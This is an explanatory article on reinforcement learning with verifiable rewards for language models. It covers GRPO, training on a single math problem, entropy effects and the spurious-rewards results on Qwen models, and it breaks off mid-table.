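# Reinforcement learning on a handful of prompts and with spurious rewards

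## Background: how rewards train a language model, and what was expected before 2025

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. Most research on it uses mathematics problems. The model writes several responses to a problem, the program compares each final answer with a key, and the training algorithm makes the matching responses more probable and the others less so. Developers apply RLVR after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

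In 2025 researchers reported that RLVR could sharply raise some models' mathematics scores even when the training set was a single problem or the rewards were random or wrong. They disagreed about the cause, and much of the argument since then has been about whether such training teaches a model how to answer particular prompts or changes how it behaves on prompts in general.

### Prompts as contexts, responses as actions

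The simplest formal description of RLVR is a contextual bandit. In this problem, a learner sees some information, called the context, picks an action, collects a reward and starts afresh. The best action depends on the context. Most reinforcement learning is harder because each action also changes the situation the learner faces next. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) states that the standard reinforcement learning problem reduces to a contextual bandit if actions have no effect on the next state.

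RLVR meets that condition if one counts a whole response as a single action. The prompt x is the context, the response y is the action, and the reward r(x, y) is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if not. *Back to Basics* (2024) recommends this view for language models because the reward arrives only once the response is complete. Training then looks for the model parameters θ that maximize the expected reward

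$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

where ρ is the distribution from which training prompts come and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model, which reinforcement learning calls the policy, gives response y to prompt x. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, the hard part is exploration: the rewards carry little noise, but right answers may be rare in an enormous space of possible responses.

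Nothing in this objective explains why practice on one prompt should help with another. Suppose the policy were a lookup table, with a separate number θ_{x,y} for every pair of prompt and response. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) writes out such a policy:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\theta_{x,y})}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\theta_{x,y'})}.$$

Differentiating the expected reward with respect to one entry of the table gives

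$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_{x,y}}=\rho(x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big[r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big],$$

where r̄(x) is the average reward that the policy earns on prompt x. If the training set contains a single problem, ρ(x) is zero for every other prompt, and so is every derivative that belongs to another prompt. The table would learn its one problem and answer all the others exactly as before.

A real language model has no separate row for each prompt. The same weights produce every response, so an update computed on one problem changes the probabilities on all of them. When training on one problem improves the answers to 500 different ones, all of the improvement must come through those shared weights. Sharing weights explains how one prompt can affect another, but it is far from clear why the effect should be a large gain in accuracy.

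Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, make the point exact. They take a known formula for how a policy drifts when training follows the exact gradient in very small steps. With a single training prompt x*, the formula has one term. The log-probability of response y on some other prompt x changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathrm{Cov}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x^*)}\big[\,r(x^*,y'),\;K\big((x,y),(x^*,y')\big)\big].$$

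Here Cov is the covariance over the responses y' that the model might give to x*, and K is the inner product of the gradients of log π_θ(y | x) and log π_θ(y' | x*). K is large when the same weight changes favor both y on the unseen prompt x and y' on the training prompt x*. A response to an unseen prompt therefore gains probability if its K is larger on average with the rewarded responses than with the unrewarded ones. In a lookup table, K is zero for any two different prompts.

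They also compared the two kinds of policy, using a transformer with about 100,000 parameters and 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The checker accepted the right product and one planted wrong answer per problem. When each problem had its own planted answer, the planted answers ended with 2.5% of the rewarded probability. When all 64 problems shared the same one, it ended with 16.0%, though this varied widely between runs. The share in the base model was 12.8%. In a lookup table that began with the same output probabilities, the final share barely depended on how many problems had the same planted answer. In the transformer, training on a problem where a wrong answer was rejected also lowered that answer's probability on other problems, and training on a problem where it was accepted raised it. A model this small can't show how large these effects are in a model with billions of weights.

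### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Most of the studies in this dispute use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its mathematics model, introduced. Older methods train a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, called rollouts, and judges each one against the group's average. In the notation used above, GRPO maximizes

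$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t}\frac{u_{i,t}-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]}{G\,|y_i|}\right],\qquad u_{i,t}=\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big).$$

The symbols are as follows:

- The expectation 𝔼 runs over prompts x and over the groups of rollouts sampled for them.
- G is the number of rollouts in a group, y_i is the i-th rollout, |y_i| is its length in tokens, and t counts the tokens.
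- w_{i,t} is the probability of token t under the current policy π_θ, divided by its probability under π_old, the policy that produced the rollouts. Both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before t.
- A_i is the advantage of rollout i, and ε is the clipping limit; both have their definitions below.
- D_KL measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model π_ref, usually the model at the start of training, and β sets the weight of that penalty.

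Researchers use several variants of the objective. For example, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) omits the penalty and the division by length.

The advantage measures how much better a rollout did than its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where r_i is the reward of rollout i and std is the standard deviation. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to a stray comma.

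If 6 of the 8 rollouts in a group are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433, about +0.58, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.75)/0.433, about −1.73. The total advantage of the two wrong rollouts is therefore equal in magnitude to that of the six right ones. A rare success is reinforced more strongly. If only one of the 8 were right, its advantage would be about +2.65, and that of each wrong rollout would be about −0.38.

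If all 8 are right or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes no signal. GRPO can therefore learn only from problems that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. When all the rewards are equal, the standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing zero by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes.

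The clipping rule predates GRPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it so that an algorithm could make several updates from one batch of samples without drifting too far from the policy that produced them. With the paper's suggested limit of ε = 0.2, once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen by 20%, for example from 0.50 to 0.60, raising it further no longer improves the objective. The same applies to lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage once it has fallen by 20%. The rule limits only changes that would improve the objective, so if an update has moved a token's probability the wrong way, the full correction still applies. On seven simulated robot tasks, the paper's algorithm, PPO, scored 0.82 on a normalized scale with clipping and −0.39 without it. Clipping has no effect on the first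 update from a batch, because every ratio w is then exactly 1, so it had no effect in DeepSeek's own GRPO run, which made only one update per batch.

Policy entropy measures how spread out the model's choices are. For a prompt x it is

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta)=-\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

A model that picks evenly among four responses has an entropy of log 4, about 1.39. One that gives 97% of the probability to a single response and 1% to each of the other three has an entropy of about 0.17. Low entropy means that repeated samples look alike, whether or not they are right. A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so researchers often measure the entropy of the next-token distribution and average it over many positions.

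### The tests and the models

Three math benchmarks recur throughout this literature. MATH-500 has 500 competition-style problems. The other two come from American school contests, the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The 2023 AMC set has only 40 questions and the 2024 AIME set only 30, so a single question is worth 2.5 percentage points on AMC and 3.3 on AIME, compared with 0.2 on MATH-500.

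The usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems the model gets right when it writes one answer to each. On smaller test sets, researchers commonly sample several answers per problem and average the results. Under pass@k, a problem counts as solved if any of k sampled answers is right. Under maj@k, it counts as solved if the most common answer among the k samples is right.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten models from the main open families, and their choice of models has shaped the debate. Only the Qwen2.5-Math models had pretraining specialized for mathematics. Alibaba and Meta published the weights of their models but not the training text. The Allen Institute for AI published both for OLMo 2, so outsiders can trace the model's behavior back to its training text. Shao and colleagues found that models in the same family tend to respond similarly to a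 given reward, and they conjecture that this is because their pretraining data are similar.

| Model | Developer | Pretraining | MATH-500 before RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Alibaba | Specialized for mathematics | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | General | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta | General, then instruction training | 36.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Allen Institute for AI | General, with public data | 9.0% |

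The number before the B is the parameter count in billions. The first two models were the standard ones in open RLVR research in 2025, and many papers tested no others.

### What researchers expected

Researchers generally expected more problems and cleaner labels to help. A training set represents the wider range of problems the model should learn to solve. A model can raise its reward on a few problems by memorizing their answers, but with many problems it has to find methods that work across them. DeepSeek accordingly trained on about 144,000 questions, and the open projects of early 2025 used between 8,000 and 150,000. With training sets this large, gains on other tests were not surprising. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used only questions related to MATH and the grade-school set GSM8K, yet the model improved on every benchmark in DeepSeek's report, including Chinese ones.

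By the same reasoning, correct labels were expected to matter, because the reward is the only part of the objective that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *DeepSeekMath* warned that current algorithms rely fully on the reward signal, even though about 20% of the labels were wrong in a carefully annotated dataset of solution steps, and it called for methods that could withstand such noise. According to Chen and colleagues, classical reinforcement learning would predict that a reward unrelated to the truth encourages bad actions and hinders learning. The drift formula predicts a milder result for a coin-toss reward, which should cause no change on average, on the training prompt or any other, because a reward that ignores the response has zero covariance with K.

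*DeepSeekMath* had already reported evidence against the idea that rewards teach new mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised the model's maj@k (how often the most common of k sampled answers is right) but not its pass@k (how often at least one of them is right). The model gave right answers more consistently after this training, but the earlier version could solve as many problems when sampled many times. *DeepSeekMath* concluded that the gain seemed to come from favoring right answers that were already among the model's likely ones, not from stronger fundamental abilities. If so, the training needs to supply much less information than teaching new mathematics would, and a small or poor training set might be enough.

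### A warning from machine translation

Machine translation researchers had met a similar problem years earlier. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German-to-English system with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that raises the probability of each sampled output in proportion to its reward. The reward was BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. Training raised the system's BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every output a reward of 1, regardless of quality, the score rose to 30.72.

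Their explanation was a "peakiness effect". A pretrained system mostly samples tokens to which it already assigns high probability. If every sample earns a positive reward, those tokens tend to become even more probable, and the output distribution becomes more peaked. With the BLEU reward, the average next-token entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82. Simulations showed that the training could do little else. In 100,000 steps, it made the best token the most probable one only if that token had started in second place. The right token lay outside the top three in about half of the real system's errors.

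Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) disputed the conclusion in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. When they adapted a system to a new kind of text, informative rewards added up to 4.5 BLEU points with the same family of algorithms and 6.7 with a related one. A constant reward made the distribution more peaked, with little or no improvement in the translations. On text like that of pretraining, the real reward added only about half a point. They suggested that this explained the earlier result, because a meaningless reward can look as good as a real one when a model has little left to learn from the feedback.

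That explanation does not easily apply to the Qwen results, where the gains are tens of points rather than fractions of a point. The original mechanism does not apply either, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a constant reward gives every rollout an advantage of zero. Choshen and colleagues themselves found that their system stopped learning when they subtracted the constant. The control experiment is still relevant, however. A gain under a real reward is weak evidence that the reward caused it until someone has run the same training with an uninformative reward, and few RLVR papers before mid-2025 had done so.

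### Cutting the training set sixfold

The belief in large training sets came under pressure first. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, posted in February 2025, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,523 problems from the MATH dataset and recorded the reward on each problem in every pass through the data. They scored each problem by how closely its curve followed the average curve:

$$s_i=1-\frac{\sum_k\big(r_i^k-r_{\mathrm{avg}}^k\big)^2}{\sum_k\big(1-r_{\mathrm{avg}}^k\big)^2},$$

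where r_i^k is the reward on problem i in pass k and r_avg^k is the average over all problems. The score penalizes a problem that the model never solves. It also gives a low mark to one that the model solves from the start, since such a curve has no rise to match. Keeping the problems with a score above 0.6 left 1,389, about a sixth of the set. The team then trained the base model afresh on these, using PPO and not GRPO.

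| Training set | Problems | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 52.4% | 16.7% | 52.5% |
| Full set | 8,523 | 76.6% | 32.5% | 61.9% |
| Selected by score | 1,389 | 78.0% | 32.5% | 63.8% |
| Chosen at random | 1,389 | 66.0% | 25.8% | 56.3% |

Training on the selected sixth of the problems worked as well as training on the full set. The paper concluded that the choice of problems matters more than their number, and the selected subset's 12-point lead over the random subset on MATH-500 supports this. However, the method saves no computation the first time, because the scores used to select problems come from a training run on the full set. The random subset, also a sixth of the problems, still produced more than half of the full gain on MATH-500. All of these results came from one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the experiment did not establish how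 far below 1,389 the number of problems could go.

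## April 2025: training on a single math problem

The LIMR experiment used a training set of 1,389 problems. In April 2025, Wang, Yang and colleagues reduced the set to one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of that problem, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. The same model also reached 73.6% when trained on the full pool of 1,209 problems from which they had picked the one. This method, one-example training, is also called 1-shot RLVR.

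### Choosing the problem

The pool was a random sample from DeepScaleR, a public collection of about 40,000 problems that includes past AMC and AIME questions. Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the whole pool for 500 steps. In each step, the software samples a batch of rollouts and updates the model on them. They recorded the model's accuracy on every problem in each pass through the data and ranked the problems by how much that accuracy varied:

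$$v_i=\mathrm{var}(s_{i,1},\dots,s_{i,E}),$$

where s_{i,e} is the average accuracy on problem i in pass e, and E is the number of passes. A problem that the model always solves, or never solves, has a score of zero. One that goes from mostly wrong to mostly right during training has a high score.

They chose this measure because earlier work had found that the variance of the reward matters for reinforcement learning. But v_i corresponds only loosely to the variance GRPO learns from, which is among the rewards of rollouts sampled at the same time. If the model solves a problem half the time in every pass, those rewards vary a lot, yet the problem's v_i is close to zero.

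The top-ranked problem is about the pressure P of wind on a sail, which is proportional to the sail's area A and the cube of the wind speed V, so P = kAV³. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. The task is to find the wind speed at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds. The first set of values gives k = 4/(2 × 8³) = 1/256. The second then gives V³ = 32 × 256/4 = 2048, so V is about 12.699 miles per hour.

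The dataset's answer key is 12.8, which is slightly wrong. The base model could already do nearly all of the calculation. In 128 samples, it usually got as far as the cube root of 2048, and 57.8% of the samples ended with 12.7 or 12.70. Only 6.3% ended with 12.8, the rewarded answer. Training therefore began by favoring the less accurate answer, although changing the key to 12.7 made little difference to the final scores. If 6.3% of training rollouts also gave 12.8 at the start, about 40% of the groups of eight would contain at least one rewarded answer, which is enough for GRPO to begin learning.

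The 73.6% result came from a different problem, ranked 13th. The task is to find the slope parameter m of a line that cuts a chord of length 4 from the circle through three given points. The answer key's value, 4/3, is correct, and 21.9% of the base model's samples gave that answer.

To train on one problem, Wang and colleagues copied it until it filled a batch of 128. According to Wang's conference slides of the same title, they did this only because the training software needs at least one prompt for each processor. The model wrote 8 rollouts for each copy, or 1,024 per step, and the software made 8 updates from them, so the clipping rule could take effect. Training minimized the loss

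$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}+0.001\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}-0.001\,\bar{\mathcal{H}}.$$

Here L_policy is GRPO's clipped objective with its sign reversed, D_KL is the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and H̄ is the average next-token entropy over the rollouts. The last term is subtracted, so minimizing the loss pushes the model toward less confident, more varied output. GRPO does not require this entropy term, which was a default of the training software, but several of the findings depend on it.

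### Results on Qwen and other models

Wang and colleagues tested each model on six benchmarks: MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, Minerva Math (272 undergraduate science and mathematics questions) and 675 contest problems from OlympiadBench. Training on the circle problem alone raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 17.6% to 35.7%, and training on the full pool raised it to 35.9%. Training on the wind and circle problems together gave 36.6%, about the same as the 36.7% from the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set.

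They trained the other models on the wind problem, which they had picked from the training record of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The table shows averages over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Before RLVR | Wind problem only | Full pool of 1,209 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6% | 37.1% | 38.2% |
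| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |

Training on the wind problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 79.2% on MATH-500, slightly above the 78.6% it reached with the full pool. On the six-benchmark average, the full pool was ahead for every model. The wind problem gave 95% of the full pool's gain on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 87% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the two base models that Alibaba had specialized for mathematics, but only 58% to 65% on the other four models.

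Training on a few more problems closed much of the gap. Four problems brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to an average of 42.5%, and 16 brought Qwen2.5-1.5B to 21.0%. The algorithm made little difference. With PPO in place of GRPO, training on the wind problem brought Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 33.8%, compared with 35.4% for the pool.

The gains on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were small and did not last. Its MATH-500 score rose from 40.8% to 45.8% with the wind problem, to 49.4% with the wind and circle problems, and to 43.2% with the full pool. In almost every Llama run, scores began to fall before step 200, although training on the full pool stayed stable for longer than training on a few problems. The distilled model, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on long reasoning texts, also had scores that fell after about 100 steps when it trained on one problem, but it kept improving for longer with 4 or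 16 problems.

Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and reported the one with the best average on the six benchmarks. Choosing a checkpoint by its test score favors every trained model over the untrained one, which has only a single score. The trained models also had a small advantage because the training software stored them at higher precision than the published version. Stored that way, the untrained 1.5B model scored 39.6% instead of 36.0% on MATH-500. Neither effect could account for a gain of 37 points, but they matter more for Llama, where the average rose by 1.5 points.

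A single problem that the model can already almost solve teaches it very little new mathematics. Wang and colleagues therefore took their results as evidence that the base model already had the reasoning ability and that training made the model use it. This agrees with *DeepSeekMath*'s finding that reinforcement learning raised maj@k but not pass@k. However, based on their own controls, Wang and colleagues attributed a large part of the gain to answers in the proper format, so the size of the gain does not measure how much hidden reasoning ability the base model had.

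### Which problems work

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 14 problems, one per run, taken from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. Most of the problems worked fairly well. The table shows the best MATH-500 score for ten of these runs and the step at which it occurred.

| Rank | Problem | Best MATH-500 | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wind pressure on a sail | 74.0% | 1,860 |
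| 2 | Common divisors of two numbers | 70.6% | 220 |
| 7 | Limit of a recursive sequence | 64.0% | 580 |
| 11 | Pairs of integers modulo 43 | 64.0% | 20 |
| 13 | Chord of a circle | 74.4% | 1,940 |
| 605 | A precalculus problem | 71.8% | 1,040 |
| 1,201 | Angles of a quadrilateral | 71.4% | 940 |
| 1,207 | Folded sheet of paper (wrong key) | 54.0% | 100 |
| 1,208 | Two-part probability problem (too hard) | 45.0% | 240 |
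| 1,209 | Higher derivatives of a function | 72.2% | 1,140 |

Twelve of the 14 problems raised the score by 28 to 38 points, and the gains extended to subjects other than that of the training problem. The ranking was a poor guide within this group, as the last-ranked problem, number 1,209, did better than numbers 2, 7 and 11. Wang and colleagues wrote that their criterion was not necessarily the best. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 16 top-ranked problems gave an average score of 42.5%, slightly above the 40.2% from 16 random problems or from the wind problem alone.

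The two weakest problems are the ones on which the model almost never earned a reward. Problem 1,207 has a wrong answer key, 4/5 instead of 2/3. Problem 1,208 has a correct key, 961/1280, but the model hardly ever found that answer. GRPO therefore had almost nothing to learn from, yet the scores rose by 18 and 9 points, so something other than the reward was also raising them.

The wording of a problem matters too. The base model struggled mainly with the last step of the wind problem, so Wang and colleagues tried training on that step alone, with a prompt that asked only for the cube root of 2048. The MATH-500 score reached 65.4%, compared with 72.8% for the full problem, and the six-benchmark average was five points lower. They suggested that setting up the equation and finding k leads to more varied reasoning and so gives the model more to explore. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026)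 later reported that a synthetic problem combining several subjects worked better than any natural problem tried, and better than larger datasets.

One-example training reduces the data needed but not the computation. Ranking the problems alone requires a run on the whole pool, although a user could skip it, since most problems that the model sometimes solves seem to work. Each step of the main run still takes 1,024 rollouts, so 2,000 steps take about two million, all answers to the same question. Wang and colleagues noted that the method may need more computation than ordinary RLVR. On MATH-500, training on the full pool reached its best score at step 1,160, well before training on the wind and circle problems did.

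### Improvement after training accuracy saturates

When the model trained on either the wind problem or the circle problem alone, training accuracy came close to 100% before step 100. Test scores kept rising after that, which Wang and colleagues called post-saturation generalization. The six-benchmark average rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the wind problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the circle problem. With the full pool, training accuracy had still not leveled off after 2,000 steps, but test scores stopped improving after about step 1,000.

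Most of the gain from the wind problem came early, however, as its MATH-500 scores show:

| Step | 0 | 20 | 60 | 500 | 1,300 | 1,860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 36.0% | 53.8% | 69.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 74.0% |

The first 60 steps account for almost 34 of the 38 points. The remaining 1,800 steps added about four.

GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every rollout is right. Wang and colleagues explained that training still had an effect because the entropy term keeps the model's output varied, so the model makes an occasional mistake and training accuracy stays above 99% but below 100%. At 99.5%, for example, about 5 of the 1,024 rollouts in a step would be wrong. Few groups then contain a mistake, but a single wrong answer among eight has an advantage of about −2.65, so each such group produces a strong update. Measurements during the run confirmed that the policy gradient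 stayed above zero after step 100.

Without the entropy term, test scores improved little after step 150. Adding it raised the average score by 2.3 points, and sampling the training rollouts at a higher temperature, which makes them more random, added another 0.8. Wang and colleagues conjectured that the solved problem acts as a check on exploration. The entropy term pushes the model to try new ways of answering, and the policy term penalizes any that make it fail the training problem. The approaches that remain may also help on other problems. They left a rigorous analysis to future work.

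At step 500 of training on the wind problem, the model answered it with an ordinary solution, and at step 1,300 with a longer one in a different style. By step 1,860 it was writing long stretches of gibberish in several languages, mixed with code fragments, with the correct calculation somewhere among them. This overfitting began after about 1,400 steps with the wind problem and 1,800 with the circle problem, by which point the model had answered the same question more than a million times.

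The trained model's answers to test problems stayed readable. One MATH-500 problem asks for the roots of (x − 3)³ + (x − 7)³ = (2x − 10)³. The base model had repeated the word "Highlight" without giving an answer. At step 1,860, the trained model wrote a normal solution and tried the rational root theorem, which it had not used at step 1,300. The same checkpoint had the run's highest MATH-500 score, 74.0%.

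The loss permits gibberish on the training problem because the reward depends only on the final answer, the entropy term favors unpredictable text, and only a weak KL penalty opposes it. It is more surprising that the gibberish stayed confined to that problem, since the early gain in accuracy, which came from the same run and the same reward, had spread to hundreds of unseen problems.

The style of test answers also changed. Wang and colleagues found that responses containing "rethink", "recheck" or "recalculate" became more common in the one-problem runs, especially after about step 1,250, and slightly less common with the full pool. These counts do not show whether the rechecking corrected any mistakes.

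An independent experiment found much smaller gains after training reward saturated. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained on eight problems drawn at random from several difficulty levels. They treated reward as saturated once it reached 99% of its maximum. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 before saturating at step 302, and at most 1.5 more afterward. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 32.1 points before saturation and at most 0.9 after it. The objective they gave has no entropy term, which may be one reason the later gains were so small.

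Their results do support the main finding that a few problems can be enough. When the eight-problem run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saturated, a run on 2,048 problems scored no higher on the math benchmarks. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did worse with eight problems. It saturated by step 55 with a gain of 10.8 points, and its best score after that was 1.9 points lower. Rahman and colleagues concluded that Llama quickly memorized the training problems and needed at least 512 to generalize well.

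### Which part of the loss is responsible

A slow improvement after perfect training accuracy resembles grokking, in which a small neural network memorizes its training data, does badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly generalizes. Grokking depends strongly on regularization such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every update. To check for grokking, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the wind problem with different parts of the loss switched on.

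| Active parts | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 7.5% |
| Policy | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Policy, weight decay | 71.4% | 16.3% |
| Policy, weight decay, KL | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| Policy, weight decay, KL, entropy | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| Policy, entropy | 75.6% | 17.1% |
| Weight decay, KL | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Weight decay, KL, entropy | 65.4% | 7.1% |
| Entropy | 63.4% | 8.8% |

The policy term, the only part that uses the reward, brought the score to 71.8% on its own. Adding weight decay and the KL penalty changed the score by at most one point, or five questions out of 500. Without the policy and entropy terms, weight decay and the KL penalty had no effect. Wang and colleagues concluded that the policy gradient is the main cause of the improvement and that the improvement is not grokking. The timing is evidence against grokking, in which test accuracy stays low long after the network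 has fitted its training data. Here, test accuracy almost doubled in the first 60 steps.

Adding the entropy term to the other three parts raised the score by four points. Tripling its coefficient gave 73.6% instead of 74.8%, and Wang and colleagues warned that too large a value could make training unstable. These comparisons all come from one model and one problem, so the smaller differences deserve little weight.

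The last row of the table is harder to explain. With the entropy term alone, the model received no reward, and training only made its answers to the wind problem less predictable. Yet its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 63.4% after 20 steps. The same training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 57.2% in 4 steps and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 40.8% to 47.8% in 10. When this training continued for longer, the output became random and accuracy soon fell to zero.

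This probably explains why the two problems that almost never earned a reward still helped. Training on several of the weaker problems peaked at about 64% on MATH-500, as did entropy training without a reward, so the reward for a right answer may have contributed little in those runs. On Llama, 10 steps without a reward did slightly better than the whole run on the wind problem, 47.8% compared with 45.8%. The Llama result is therefore weak evidence that learning from one problem works outside the Qwen family. For the wind problem on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the reward still added about 10 points on MATH-500 and nearly doubled the AIME score, which hardly changed without it.

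Wang and colleagues suspected that entropy training works by correcting the format of answers. They found that about 40% of the 1.5B base model's answers to MATH-500, and about 20% of the 7B model's, ended in endless repetition. A model stuck in a loop predicts its next token with extremely high confidence, so a small push toward less confident output might be enough to break the loop. This is the opposite of the "peakiness effect" in machine translation, where a meaningless reward made the model more confident. Wang and colleagues did not test the explanation directly.

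### Replication on other models

Shao and colleagues tried one-example training on their ten models in June 2025. Two of the original authors, Yiping Wang and Simon Du, also worked on this study, so it was not fully independent. The team used the wind problem for every model and left out the entropy term.

The method improved the Qwen models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 26.0 points on MATH-500, from 49.4% to 75.4%, compared with a gain of 29.1 points from training with ground-truth rewards on the full DeepScaleR data. The method rarely improved the Llama and OLMo models. Shao and colleagues recommended that researchers test new RLVR methods on several model families before drawing general conclusions.

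Their setup may have understated how much training on one problem can improve a model. They obtained 54.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, but when they evaluated a checkpoint that Wang and colleagues had published for the same model and problem, it scored 71.2%. They attributed the difference to their setup, mainly the missing entropy term. They also didn't look for a better problem for each model, because of the cost. The wind problem came from a ranking based on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and another model might have done better with a different problem. Even so, a method that depends on finding the right problem and entropy coefficient for each model is less general than the first results suggested.

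Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argued that the effects of one-example training depend on how well a model can already do a task, not on the model family as such. They compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles, using pass@k to measure each model's existing ability. Both models did well on two kinds of puzzle and were weak on the others, but only Qwen was strong in mathematics. Training on one example was generally effective for the task the example came from, but broader gains appeared mainly where the model was already proficient.

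Ordinary RLVR with correct rewards and a full training set did not have this limitation. On SynLogic, a set of synthetic puzzles, it raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 42.6% and Llama's from 0.8% to 21.0%, so both models could learn unfamiliar tasks from many examples. But in mathematics, full training raised Llama's MATH-500 score only from 32.5% to 38.6%. A single problem may have done so little for Llama in mathematics partly because thousands of problems did not do much more.

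## June 2025: random and wrong rewards raise Qwen's scores

One-example training uses almost no data, but its reward still depends on the model's answer. In a May 2025 blog post, Shao, Li and colleagues asked how little information a reward can carry for RLVR to still work. They kept a large training set and weakened the reward in stages until it was assigned at random. Their June paper, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards.

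### The five rewards

Every run used GRPO and problems from DeepScaleR, the collection Wang and colleagues had drawn their pool from. In each step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 64 problems, and GRPO updated the model 8 times using these 1,024 responses. Shao and colleagues left out the KL penalty and the entropy term, so the score gains can't come from the entropy term, which had raised scores without any reward in the one-example study.

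Each reward is either 0 or 1:

- Ground-truth reward: 1 if the final answer matches the answer key.
- Majority-vote reward: 1 if the final answer matches the model's own most common answer. The team sampled 64 answers to each problem before training and kept the winner as a fixed label, right or wrong.
- Format reward: 1 if the response contains at least one non-empty `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command that draws a box around an answer. The contents of the box don't matter. Qwen2.5-Math's standard prompt asks for a boxed answer, so this reward partly trains the model to follow its instructions.
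- Random reward: 1 with probability γ and 0 otherwise, whatever the response. The main runs used γ = 0.5.
- Incorrect-label reward: 1 if the final answer matches a particular wrong answer. The team took the majority-vote labels and kept only the problems on which the label was wrong.

The incorrect-label reward is given only for answers that match the incorrect label, so right answers and other wrong answers get nothing. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), a later study of whether Qwen had memorized test problems, used this reward and an inverted one, which is given for every wrong answer.

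Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500. After 300 steps, its score had risen as follows:

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Share of the ground-truth gain |
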